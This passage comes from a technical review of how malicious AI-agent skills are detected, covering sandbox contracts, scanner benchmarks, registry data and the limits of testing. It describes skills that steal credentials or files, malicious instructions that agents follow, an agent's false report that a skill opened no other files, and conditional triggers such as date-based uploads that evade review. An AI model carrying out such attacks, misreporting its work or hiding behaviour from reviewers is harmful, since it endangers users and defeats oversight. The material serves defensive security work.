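*S* = min(100, *e*ₘₐₓ + 0.1 × *R* + *B*),

where *e*ₘₐₓ is the highest pattern score, *R* is the sum of the others, and *B* is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent groups of evidence. A score of 35 or more indicates malice.

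For example, suppose a skill contains a specific medium-severity command that the agent didn't run, which scores 70 × 0.70 = 49. The records also show a low-severity action, which scores 40 but adds only 4 to the total, making it 53 before any bonus. A high-severity suspicion with little support would score 55, but the limit reduces it to 30, so it can't reach the threshold without other evidence. The low-severity action could reach the threshold alone, unless one of the system's extra limits on ambiguous behaviour applied. The study didn't test how much the results depend on these numbers.

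The final layer is a group of language models. A planner assigns questions to smaller models, and an evaluator weighs their answers along with the evidence from the other layers. The evaluator can stop early when the dynamic score is high. If it has not reached a verdict after three rounds, the case is supposed to go to a person.

The test used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, and gave the same group of models different combinations of evidence.

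| Evidence the models received | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 |
| Contents and static findings | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 |
| Contents and dynamic findings | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 |
| All of these | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

Dynamic evidence helped most. Static findings alone made the models much too reluctant to call a skill malicious, but adding them to the dynamic findings helped catch five more malicious skills. The full system had a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 8%. Each skill had only one sandbox run, so another run might have produced different evidence.

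One of the five false alarms shows how a model can reach the wrong verdict from reasonable evidence. The skill, research-lookup, includes instructions to install a vendor's program with a command that downloads and immediately runs a script. The skill also sends an API key, which works like a password, to the service it uses. The dynamic score was 27.5, below the threshold. The system's report describes the installation command as benign with 100% confidence, and also as remote code execution with 92% confidence. It treats the ordinary use of the key as data theft. The final verdict was "malware", with a score of 92.

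The system sent none of the 140 cases, including this one, to a person. It could signal uncertainty but never did, even though 17 of its verdicts were wrong.

### Letting fixed rules decide

Zhao and colleagues use runtime evidence to check specific warnings from a static scanner called SCS. In SCS, a model translates each relevant step in SKILL.md into a simple program statement, such as reading a file or sending a web request. Software links these statements to the skill's scripts and follows data between them, tracking its origin, its sensitivity and the operations that produced it. Fixed rules then look for dangerous combinations, such as a private file reaching a web request. This lets SCS connect the PowerPoint skill's "backup" instruction to the script that uploads the presentation.

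In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, SCS caught 95% of the malicious ones, averaged across five models. It also flagged about 24% of the harmless ones, so its findings need further checking.

For each suspicion, the researchers prepare a realistic request that should lead the agent to the suspicious step. Suppose SCS finds that a skill may steal an SSH key, a file that lets its owner log in to other computers. The sandbox contains a fake key with a unique marker, and the agent receives an ordinary task involving a private code repository. Fixed rules then assign one of three results:

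- *Confirmed*: the run reached the suspicious step and the records show the predicted harm, such as the marker leaving in a web request.
- *Refuted*: the run reached the step under complete monitoring and the predicted harm didn't occur.
- *Inconclusive*: the run didn't reach the step, or the records are too incomplete to support either of the other results.

A model may help write the request, but no model's assessment affects the result. A "refuted" result applies only to that suspicion in that run, so the skill may still be harmful in some other way.

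The researchers applied this procedure to the 2,473 ClawHub skills that SCS had flagged. People then reviewed the static and runtime evidence together and confirmed 627 of the skills, about a quarter, as malicious. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many suspicions fell into each class, so the study doesn't establish how accurate the runtime rules would be without human review. Two publishers produced 88% of the confirmed skills, so the researchers tested the procedure on less variety than the total suggests.

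### Which clauses need a model

A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same records, and reassuring text in the trace doesn't affect the result. But the rule covers only behaviour its author anticipated. A model can take a skill's purpose into account, such as a research skill's need to send its key to the service that issued it. It can also identify an innocent explanation and still reach the wrong verdict, as happened in the research-lookup case.

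Only two clauses in the invoice contract need a model. One requires a request to rename invoices. "Tidy up the scans from March" may or may not be such a request, and no list of phrases would cover every way of asking.

The other, on the closing message, needs a model for only part of the work. The model can list the files that the message describes as renamed, and a program can compare this list with the folder. Some evidence suggests that a structured check of this kind helps. In their study of coding agents' work reports, Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the records, guided by a list of common kinds of false claim. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%. The same model scored about 80% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The test used ordinary programming sessions, so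 it doesn't show how the detector would handle text that an attacker wrote to mislead it.

*StructureClaw* (2026), a system for testing agents on structural engineering, reports model-dependent results separately from the results of fixed checks. A skill review should do the same so the user can see which findings might change with a different reviewer model.

The host also needs to decide in advance what happens when a rule and a model disagree. BIV's override rule can only make a verdict stricter. SkillSentry, by Li and colleagues, lets a model downgrade certain findings if the task legitimately required the action, but the model can't give a verdict of "unsafe" without evidence from a run. Pandey and colleagues apply most increases in severity automatically and hold every decrease until a person has reviewed it.

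When a written contract absolutely prohibits an action, it would be a mistake to let the model excuse a recorded breach. If the prohibition is too strict, the host can change the contract and repeat the test. The model can still raise concerns that the rules don't cover, and a person can look into them.

The contract must also specify whether an attempt counts. SkillSentry requires a completed effect, so a failed command isn't enough for an unsafe verdict. That makes sense when the test environment lets the action finish. But a sandbox that blocks the internet prevents any upload from finishing, so a clause against contacting outside addresses should also cover attempts.

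### A worked trace for the invoice skill

Suppose the host runs three of the invoice skill's evaluation actions. In the plain test, the user names the March folder of ten dummy invoices. The decoy test adds a fake password file. In the vague test, the user doesn't say which of two folders to use.

| Test | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The agent opens SKILL.md and runs the skill's script | Tool calls |
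| Plain | The script reads the ten invoices, creates a temporary file for the text it extracts, and deletes that file | File log |
| Plain | Nine invoices have correct new names and the illegible one keeps its old name | File comparison |
| Plain | The closing message lists the nine new names and the unchanged file | Agent's message |
| Decoy | The script opens the fake password file | File log |
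| Decoy | Two seconds later, the script tries to contact an unapproved address and the sandbox blocks it | Network log |
| Decoy | The same nine invoices have correct new names | File comparison |
| Decoy | The closing message lists the names correctly and adds that the skill opened no other files | Agent's message |
| Vague | A set-up error has left both folders out of the sandbox | Set-up log |
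| Vague | The agent looks for invoices, finds none and stops without opening SKILL.md | Tool calls |

Monitoring worked throughout, and every run stayed within the limits on time and tool calls. The reviewer can now mark each clause.

| Clause | Plain test | Decoy test | Vague test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Waits for a request that names one folder | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
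| 2. Leaves the user's other files alone | Satisfied | Violated | Not tested | Violated |
| 3. Contacts no outside address and reads no passwords | Satisfied | Violated | Not tested | Violated |
| 4. Gives files the correct names | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not tested | Satisfied |
| 5. Reports the new names accurately | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not tested | Satisfied |
| 6. Stays within the limits | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not tested | Satisfied |

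The contract doesn't mention temporary files, but this one is harmless. Clause 2 protects the user's files, and the script created this file itself and then removed it. The reviewer should record it without marking a violation. If the script had left the extracted text where other programs could read it, that would be a greater concern for the host.

Opening the password file clearly violates clauses 2 and 3, and the attempted connection violates clause 3 again. The agent's statement that the skill opened no other files is false. Clause 5 is still satisfied, because it covers only which files have new names. The reviewer should report the false statement separately, and the host might want to broaden clause 5.

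Clause 1 remains untested for two reasons. In the plain and decoy tests, the user had already named a folder, so the skill had no chance to act too soon. The vague test would have provided that chance, but it failed. *StructureClaw* calls the first situation "inapplicable" and the second "unavailable". Only an unavailable result makes the whole test unsuccessful, because evidence the test should have produced is missing.

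### Why a failed run is not a pass

The vague test produced no file changes and no network traffic. A program that looked only for violations would find none and mark clauses 2, 3 and 6 as satisfied, although the skill never ran. Any skill, including one that steals passwords, would get the same result in a sandbox with missing folders.

Counting failed runs as passes also makes repeated testing look stronger than it is. Suppose a skill uploads files in half of the runs that reach it. Five valid runs would all show no upload only 3% of the time. If three of the five failed during set-up and the host counted them as passes, only two could reveal the upload, and the skill would appear clean 25% of the time.

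The host should fix the set-up and repeat the test. If the test still cannot be completed, the verdict for that clause should remain "not tested", much like RSA's "uncertain" verdict. SkillSentry similarly reports "no verified violation" only if every required test was completed.

### Combining runs that disagree

Repeated runs of an unchanged test can produce different results. In the module-loading experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model Qwen3.8-Max identified the danger in two trials of the same task. In one, it isolated every later Python run and the payload never executed. In the other, it wrote that it shouldn't run the file, then ran a library from the same folder, which loaded the file.

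If a behaviour is absolutely prohibited, one violation in reliable records should be enough to fail the skill. If the invoice skill opened the password file in one run out of five, a majority vote across the runs would pass it, but the user would still install a skill that sometimes reads passwords. The report should also include how many runs had the violation, to help whoever investigates the cause.

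This rule is less suitable for a model's opinion, because the model makes mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of five harmless runs 23% of the time. The host can ask the reviewer to judge the same trace again in a new conversation. If the answers differ, the disagreement comes from the reviewer, not the skill, and a person should read the disputed events.

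Five clean runs are only modest evidence of safety, so the host should report "no violation in five runs" rather than "safe".

Quality clauses can allow some failures. *AgentAssay* (2026) compares a required success rate with a confidence interval, the range of true success rates consistent with the results. An agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a requirement of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs has an interval of about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. At the same 90% success rate, the result is still inconclusive after 100 runs, but the agent passes after 200.

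Few hosts will run an invoice skill 200 times. By the same method, the skill would need 22 runs to meet the 85% requirement even if every run succeeded. A host that can run it only five times should report how many runs succeeded and not claim to have measured a success rate.

### What a usable report contains

A report should let somebody who distrusts the reviewer check its verdict. For the decoy test, the main entry could look like this.

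| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | 3. The skill must not contact any outside address or read any password, key or login token. |
| Event | The skill's script opened the decoy password file and then tried to contact an unapproved address. |
| Evidence | The relevant lines of the file and network logs, with times and the process that made each request |
| Decision | Violated, according to a fixed rule |
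| Uncertainty | The sandbox blocked the connection, so the records don't show what the script would have sent. The test ran once. |

The uncertainty doesn't weaken the finding, because either action breaks the clause. But the report shouldn't include a claim that the skill stole a password, because nobody observed a theft.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* writes its reports in SARIF, a standard format that other security tools can read. One published excerpt flags a skill called evm-blockchain-monitor for data theft, with 95% confidence, and cites the lines of SKILL.md that contain the suspicious commands, so a reader can check them. The excerpt doesn't show whether the agent ran those commands, so the finding could describe something the agent did or only something the file told it to do.

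The research-lookup report also has citations, but they didn't prevent the mistake. It labels every major finding an "error", including the finding that the test run produced no evidence of malware. If the report had separated observed actions from the model's interpretations, a reader could have seen at once that the "malware" verdict rested on interpretation.

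## How accurate reviews have been across benchmarks and registries

Most developers of skill reviewers have measured accuracy on skills they chose themselves, which makes their results hard to compare. A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled examples, so researchers can test several reviewers on the same skills. The benchmarks so far mainly test reviewers that read a skill's files and provide much less evidence about reviewers that judge a test run. They also show that a reviewer's score depends strongly on which skills are in the collection.

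### How MalSkillBench checked its attacks

*MalSkillBench* contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real registries and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. A language model generated the other 3,214.

The researchers divided attacks into 108 combinations of where the attack is (the code, the instructions or both), what harm it does, and how the attacker inserts it. For each combination, a model that no longer refuses harmful requests wrote skills that looked like popular harmless ones but contained an attack adapted from known malware or prompt injections.

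A coding agent then loaded each skill in a sandbox and received a request that suited the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring software recorded network connections, file activity and processes. A skill entered the benchmark if these records contained a sign of the attack that the generator had specified in advance, such as a connection to a particular address, or if a second model was at least 70% confident that the harmful behaviour had occurred. Otherwise, the generator received an explanation of the failure and could try again, up to three times. In the end, 86% of the candidates passed, including 94.5% of those with attacks in code and 75.8% of those with attacks in instructions.

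Passing is weaker evidence that an attack works when the attack is in the skill's instructions. A skill still passed if the agent noticed the malicious instruction and refused to follow it, because the refusal showed that the skill contained something objectionable. Some of these attacks may therefore never have worked on the agent that tested them.

The harmless set was the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed the registry's own screening. Popular skills make a demanding test because attackers often imitate them and a false alarm would affect many users. But the screening included VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. VirusTotal was also one of the scanners in the comparison, which gave it an advantage in avoiding false positives.

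### What the 12 scanners caught

The comparison covered 12 scanner set-ups, with two products appearing both with and without a language model. These six show the range of results.

| Scanner | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 88.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 85.6% |
| Cisco, with a model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 80.7% |
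| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 49.0% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 43.8% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 35.5% |

Sentry's scanner had the best F1 score and missed only 64 malicious skills, but it also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones.

*MalSkillBench* says in its abstract that the strongest scanner detects 98.4% of malicious code and that its detection rate collapses on malicious instructions. The detailed results don't support this. That scanner, Sentry, caught 98.4% of all the attacks, including 99.8% of those in code and 97.6% of those in instructions. Detection rates fell much more between code and instructions for other scanners, from 99.2% to 74.8% for AI-Infra-Guard, from 96.5% to 83.1% for Cisco's scanner with a model, and from 46.9% to 18.7% for Cisco's rules.

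Instructions that secretly bias the agent's answers were especially hard to catch. AI-Infra-Guard found 36% of them, and Cisco's scanner, when used with a model, found 32%. Harmless skills also tell the agent what role to take and how to answer, so a reviewer has to decide whether those instructions serve the skill's advertised purpose.

Sentry's scanner used Claude Haiku 4.5, while Cisco's and Tencent's used GPT-5.4 mini, so Sentry's lead in the comparison might come partly from the model rather than the scanner itself.

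The researchers also tested 11 tools made for other purposes, either finding malicious software packages or blocking prompt injections. One flagged all 7,944 skills in the benchmark, so it caught every malicious skill but also flagged every harmless one. The tools with few false alarms missed most of the attacks. Combining one tool of each kind didn't help much, because neither kind compares a skill's code with its instructions and purpose.

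### How one campaign can reorder the ranking

Counting only the 703 malicious skills from real registries raised VirusTotal's detection rate from 21.6% to 87.9% and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%, but lowered AI-Infra-Guard's from 86.6% to 74.0%. On the registry results alone, VirusTotal looks like a better choice than AI-Infra-Guard.

Most of the real skills are variations on one attack. Two accounts published 569 of them, and 609 deliver malware, usually by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Antivirus engines are good at recognising known malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of these 609. The next three largest categories, credential theft, data theft and gaining extra privileges, together account for 66 skills. VirusTotal caught seven of those and AI-Infra-Guard caught 49.

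Giving each of the four categories equal weight reverses the ranking. VirusTotal's average detection rate becomes 33% and AI-Infra-Guard's 78%. These averages are rough because the smaller categories contain only 15 to 33 skills each, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

Counting each copy in a campaign separately also makes the sample seem larger than it is. When *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* removed duplicates, 193 of the 703 skills remained. A manual check of the labels then confirmed 148 as malicious and classified 19 as harmless and the rest as risky or unclear. The paper also confirmed only 95 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues' study had labelled malicious. Some of a scanner's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

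The full benchmark isn't a neutral ranking either, because it spreads the generated attacks roughly evenly over 108 combinations, and no real registry has such an even mixture. VirusTotal would be very useful if the same malware campaign returned. A host choosing a scanner should look at the detection rate for each kind of attack rather than rely on a single total.

### AgentTrap: the same skills before and during use

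Most benchmarks test either scanners or agents, but *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests both on the same skills. It has 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. The user's request is always ordinary, such as editing a document or preparing a report, and any attack is part of the skill's normal procedure. Ten of the malicious tasks use skills from ClawHub. For the other 81, the researchers added attacks to popular harmless skills, covering 16 types of harm.

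The researchers first ran several scanners on the files. Their own static judge, GPT-5.4 mini with a custom prompt, flagged 80 of the 91 malicious tasks and two of the 50 harmless ones. The best of the other scanners flagged 50 malicious tasks and four harmless ones.

VirusTotal flagged none of the 91 attacks. Most were new, and the researchers had replaced dangerous destinations with harmless ones, so an antivirus engine had little known malware to recognise. This is consistent with VirusTotal's 99.3% result on the malware campaign.

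The static judge probably had an advantage, because its prompt drew on the researchers' ideas about plausible attacks and they had built most of the attacks. Because the test included only 50 harmless tasks, the judge's true false positive rate could be from about 1% to 13%.

The researchers then gave the 91 malicious tasks to agents in a sandbox. Some models had only basic tools, while others ran inside a full agent program such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. The last column covers runs in which the attack never started, left no evidence, or had an unclear result.

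| Agent | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it or refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, basic tools | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, basic tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.6, basic tools | 75 | 5 | 11 |

GPT-5.4 mini flagged 80 of these tasks as a reviewer, but as an agent with basic tools it refused none of them and carried out 43 of the attacks. This is some of the clearest evidence for using a separate model call for the review. The comparison isn't perfect because only the reviewer's prompt included an instruction to look for attacks, though that difference is much of the reason for having a reviewer.

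The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why a low number of successful attacks can mislead. Successful attacks and refusals both nearly doubled when the model ran inside Claude Code instead of with basic tools. With basic tools, the agent often didn't get far enough to encounter the attack, and Zhuang and colleagues don't count those runs as successful defences. Newer models have since replaced most of these agents, so the exact figures are less useful than the pattern.

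In AgentTrap, the program or model that judged the outcome of each run had a description of the planned attack and the evidence that would confirm it. Someone reviewing a stranger's skill has neither, so AgentTrap doesn't measure how well a reviewer model can recognise an unknown attack in a trace.

### Three scanners and a judge on ClawHub

Benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, but a registry has to review whatever people publish. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues released the results of ClawHub's own reviews of the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026.

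ClawHub checks each skill in three ways. VirusTotal looks for known malware, fixed rules look for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines rules with a language model to look for risks such as excessive permissions. A model-based judge called ClawScan then receives all three results, along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of these labels. According to OpenClaw, SkillSpector's findings appear as advice to users and don't automatically block a skill.

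| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Fixed rules flagged | SkillSpector flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total. For 81.9% of these skills, only one scanner raised a flag, and all three agreed on 468. No two scanners shared more than 10.4% of their combined flags.

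Part of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and VirusTotal flagged only 5,225. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, only 16% of the skills flagged by either would have been flagged by both. The disagreement between VirusTotal and the fixed rules is more informative, because they flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common.

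The 6.8% in the bottom row is misleading because SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills. It flagged all 14 of the others. Koc and colleagues mention the missing results but still treat the low percentage as evidence that SkillSpector and VirusTotal detect different kinds of risk. That may be true, but missing results aren't evidence for it.

ClawScan's verdicts come from a model, and the released labels include no human judgements, so they aren't ground truth. The model also sees the scanners' findings before it decides, so some agreement with them is inevitable. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and call the verdicts "silver" labels. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which have an interest in how the registry and SkillSpector appear, but they published the data, so others can check their conclusions.

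The labels also cover problems other than attacks on the user. ClawScan marked one browser skill as malicious because it promotes ways around websites' bot detection. It marked a controller for Roku TV devices as suspicious because the skill didn't properly disclose some ways of sending it commands, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it for a genuine purpose.

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people with software security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements. The sample came from 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archive from March 2026.

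| Scanner | Found, of skills that people flagged | Wrongly flagged, of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner using a language model | 61% | 19% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 5% |

Human reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners flagged. They flagged any definite concern that deserved human attention, including risks to privacy or money, so a flagged skill was not necessarily malicious.

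### Why most flags are wrong when malicious skills are rare

About half of the skills in *MalSkillBench* are malicious. In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills on ClawHub, just under 1% of the skills there. By July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable on ClawHub, so the share may have fallen.

The proportion of flags that are correct is

*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*),

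where *r* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate.

Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 100 are malicious. A review with RSA's rates, 88% detection and 8% false positives, flags 88 of the malicious skills and 792 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 10% of its 880 flags are correct. A review with BIV's rates, 92.8% and 2.2%, produces about 311 flags, of which 30% are correct.

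The same calculation shows how differently other reviewers would behave in a registry. One of them, Skill-vetter, is a skill that guides an agent through reading another skill's files. Its rates come from tests with the model Qwen3.6, reported in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*.

| Rates used | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flags per 10,000 skills | Correct flags | Share correct |
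|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 88% | 8% | 880 | 88 | 10% |
| BIV | 92.8% | 2.2% | 311 | 93 | 30% |
| Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 715 | 93 | 13% |
| Sentry, with a model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 2,417 | 98 | 4% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 32 | 22 | 69% |

Reducing false positives raises the share of flags that are correct much more than catching the last few malicious skills does. If the first review caught all 100 malicious skills but wrongly flagged 8% of the others, 11% of its flags would be correct. If it caught only 88 but wrongly flagged 4% of the others, 18% would be correct.

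None of these rates is good enough for a registry to automatically block skills suspected of being malicious. Automatic blocking at RSA's rates would remove more than 5,000 harmless skills from a registry of ClawHub's size. For 90% of the blocks to be correct, the review could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 harmless skills.

Small tests can't show that a reviewer's false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000. A reviewer that raised no false alarms on 50 harmless skills could still have a true rate of nearly 6%. Showing the lower rate with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 harmless skills without a single false alarm.

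VirusTotal flagged four of 4,000 harmless skills, but this probably understates its false positive rate because those skills had already passed screening that included VirusTotal. Across ClawHub as a whole, it flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawScan called clean. Automatically blocking files that match known malware makes sense, but a vaguer VirusTotal warning needs another check.

A registry can use the other flags to decide which skills to examine next. Suppose a second review with the same 88% and 8% rates examined the 880 flagged skills, and its mistakes were independent of the first review's. It would flag 77 malicious and 63 harmless skills, so 55% of its flags would be correct. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because reviewers often make the same mistakes.

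Someone deciding on a single skill can be stricter, since rejecting a harmless skill usually means only spending time to find another. Passing the review also makes a skill less likely to be malicious. In the first example, 12 of the 9,120 skills that pass are malicious, or 0.13%, compared with 1% before the review, assuming the reviewer catches real attacks as well as it did in the test.

The calculation is also limited to guesses about malice. If reliable logs show that the invoice skill uploaded a file in breach of its contract, the host can reject the skill without knowing how common malicious skills are or what the author intended.

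### One scanner's scores on different collections

When Cisco's scanner is run with a language model, its scores depend a lot on which skills it is tested on. Four studies tested it this way, one of them on three collections of skills.

| Study and collection | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| *MalSkillBench*, full benchmark | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Li and colleagues, skills from MalSkillBench | 96.2% | 38.8% |
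| Li and colleagues, SkillTrustBench | 97.0% | 53.7% |
| Li and colleagues, HarmfulSkillBench | 5.0% | No harmless skills |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown*, 140 skills | 85% | 67% |
| *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, seven collections, with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |

The detection rates are fairly similar except on HarmfulSkillBench, which includes skills that help users do harmful things. A scanner that looks for attacks on the user is unlikely to flag those skills. Li and colleagues' own system, SkillSentry, caught 99.5% of them, but this result is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a skill will steal files.

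The false positive rates range from 18% to 67%. Differences in the scanner's version, its model and the rule for counting a flag may explain some of this range. The choice of harmless skills probably matters too, because skills that log in to online services give a scanner more opportunities for false alarms. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* found that skills' access to passwords, settings or other local data caused 36% of the mistaken findings it examined.

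### What changes when the model changes

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on the model it uses. Switching skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised the share of harmless skills it wrongly flagged from 6.3% to 30.8%, while its detection rate rose only from 93.0% to 94.6%. On the 95 confirmed malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' study, AI-Infra-Guard caught 73% with Qwen3.6 but less than 10% with DeepSeek-V4.

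The same model can give different verdicts on the same skill. When the researchers ran SkillSpector three times with Qwen3.6 on the malicious and harmless skills from that study, its verdict changed at least once for 57% of them. Its F1 score barely changed, because mistakes on some skills replaced mistakes on others. A stable F1 score therefore doesn't show that the verdict on any one skill is reliable.

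In the same study, scanners that use models had found the malicious content in 64% to 90% of the attacks they missed, depending on the scanner, but had rated its severity too low or dismissed it. Skill-vetter often dismissed malicious instructions because the skill contained no code to carry them out, although an agent could follow the instructions itself.

Skill-vetter made fewer errors with GPT-5.4 after the researchers told it not to dismiss an attack for reasons like this and described sensitive operations that are normally harmless. On a new sample of 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills from MalSkillBench, false positives fell from an average of 66 to nine, while missed attacks fell from 11 to six. The improvement didn't extend to every model. On another collection, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed more than 100 of 154 malicious skills both before and after the change.

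### Where the benchmarks agree and which scores can't be compared

In all the studies, adding a model to Cisco's rules increased false positives, and in all but one it also increased detection. The exception is *The Devil Wears Markdown*, where Cisco's rules caught 91% of malicious skills without a model and 85% with one. That study used its own alert threshold for the rules, and at that threshold they wrongly flagged 55% of harmless skills.

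Adding a model can also reduce false positives, depending on the model. SkillSpector uses one to recheck its findings. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rechecking with Qwen3.6 lowered its false positive rate from 17.3% to 7.0%, but rechecking with GPT-5.4 raised it to 22.2%.

The benchmarks disagree most about VirusTotal, which caught 88% of one set of malicious skills and none of another. Both results are believable because the first set was mostly known malware and the second was mostly new attacks. Averaging the two rates would misstate how well VirusTotal detects either kind.

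High scores can also come from learning patterns specific to one collection of skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a different project from MalSkillBench, combines skills from 13 public sources. A simple classifier that looks only at which words a skill contains had a macro-F1 of 0.932 when the skills were split at random between training and testing. Its score fell to 0.665 when the test skills came from sources it hadn't seen in training. On those unseen sources, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

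This suggests that any reviewer tuned on a public benchmark may have learned what that benchmark's harmless skills look like, and may then treat unfamiliar harmless skills as malicious. Wang and colleagues also excluded 34 skills that some sources had labelled malicious and others harmless.

The detection rates of RSA (88%), BIV (92.8%) and AgentTrap's static judge (88%) can't be used to rank the three reviewers, because each was tested on different skills. F1 scores are even harder to compare, since they also change with the share of skills that are malicious. Skill-vetter's best F1 was 0.943 on a collection where 60% of skills were malicious. With the same detection and false positive rates, its F1 would be about 0.23 in a registry where 1% were malicious.

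For the same reason, Sentry's 88.6% isn't an upper limit. On skills from MalSkillBench, Li and colleagues measured an F1 of 96.4% for SkillSentry and 97.4% for skill-vetter running on OpenClaw. They didn't test Sentry's scanner, so the figures don't establish which of the three is best. A fair comparison would test every reviewer on the same skills, with the same model where possible, and report detection and false positives separately for each kind of attack. None of these comparisons includes RSA, and only SkillSentry's developers tested it, so most of the evidence for dynamic review comes from the people who built the systems.

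## What a review cannot see

A benchmark can count the malicious skills a reviewer misses because someone labelled them beforehand. An unfamiliar third-party skill has no such label, so a clean report may mean that the skill is harmless or that the harm had no chance to appear during testing. More test runs address only some of the reasons harm might not appear.

### Behaviour that no test set off

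Suppose the invoice skill completes 30 test runs without a violation. If each run independently had probability *p* of a violation, the skill would pass all 30 with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so 9.5% is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. For *n* clean runs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* for large *n*.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Chance of meeting a trigger found in 1 of 100 requests | Chance of meeting a trigger found in 1 of 1,000 requests |
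|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 100% | 95% |

A trigger that occurs in one of every 1,000 ordinary requests would have only about a 3% chance of appearing in 30 runs. But if 1,000 people each used the skill 20 times, they would set it off about 20 times in total.

Thirty runs can also contain far fewer than 30 independent tests. Repeating each of the invoice skill's five evaluation actions six times makes 30 runs but only five different combinations of request and files. The repeats help find behaviour that varies by chance. But if the harm depends on how the user words the request, the host has sampled at most five wordings, and the bound goes back up to 45%.

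### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the skill will receive later, but an attacker can make that assumption false. Suppose the invoice skill uploads files only from 1 January onwards, and the host reviews it in December. The skill will pass every test, whether the host runs 30 or 30,000, and then break its contract on every run in January.

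*Evasive Intelligence* (2026), which applies lessons from malware analysis to AI agents, argues that even extensive testing can be unrepresentative if a system's behaviour depends on something it can detect. One of its examples is a set of language models that researchers trained to behave normally until the prompt gave a different year.

The bound can fail even when everyone is honest. A host who tests a skill only on clear scans of English invoices learns little about how it handles faded Polish receipts, no matter how many tests they run.

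Liu and colleagues, who confirmed the 157 malicious skills in two registries, acknowledge that their sandbox runs would miss skills that wait for a certain date, act only on a production system or need the user to do something first. They suggest monitoring skills for longer and varying the conditions that might trigger them.

*Cloak and Detonate* (2026) recommends more realistic and more varied sandboxes, simulated outside services, and repeated runs with differently worded requests. It also suggests forcing execution down branches that the agent would not otherwise reach. But it concedes that no dynamic test is guaranteed to expose every behaviour an attacker has hidden behind a condition. For instance, moving the sandbox's clock forward would catch the January upload, but only if the operator thought to try it.

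Safety precautions in the sandbox can hide behaviour too. When the agent skips a dangerous step, as in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, whatever would have followed that step doesn't happen either.

### Measuring how much of the skill the tests reached

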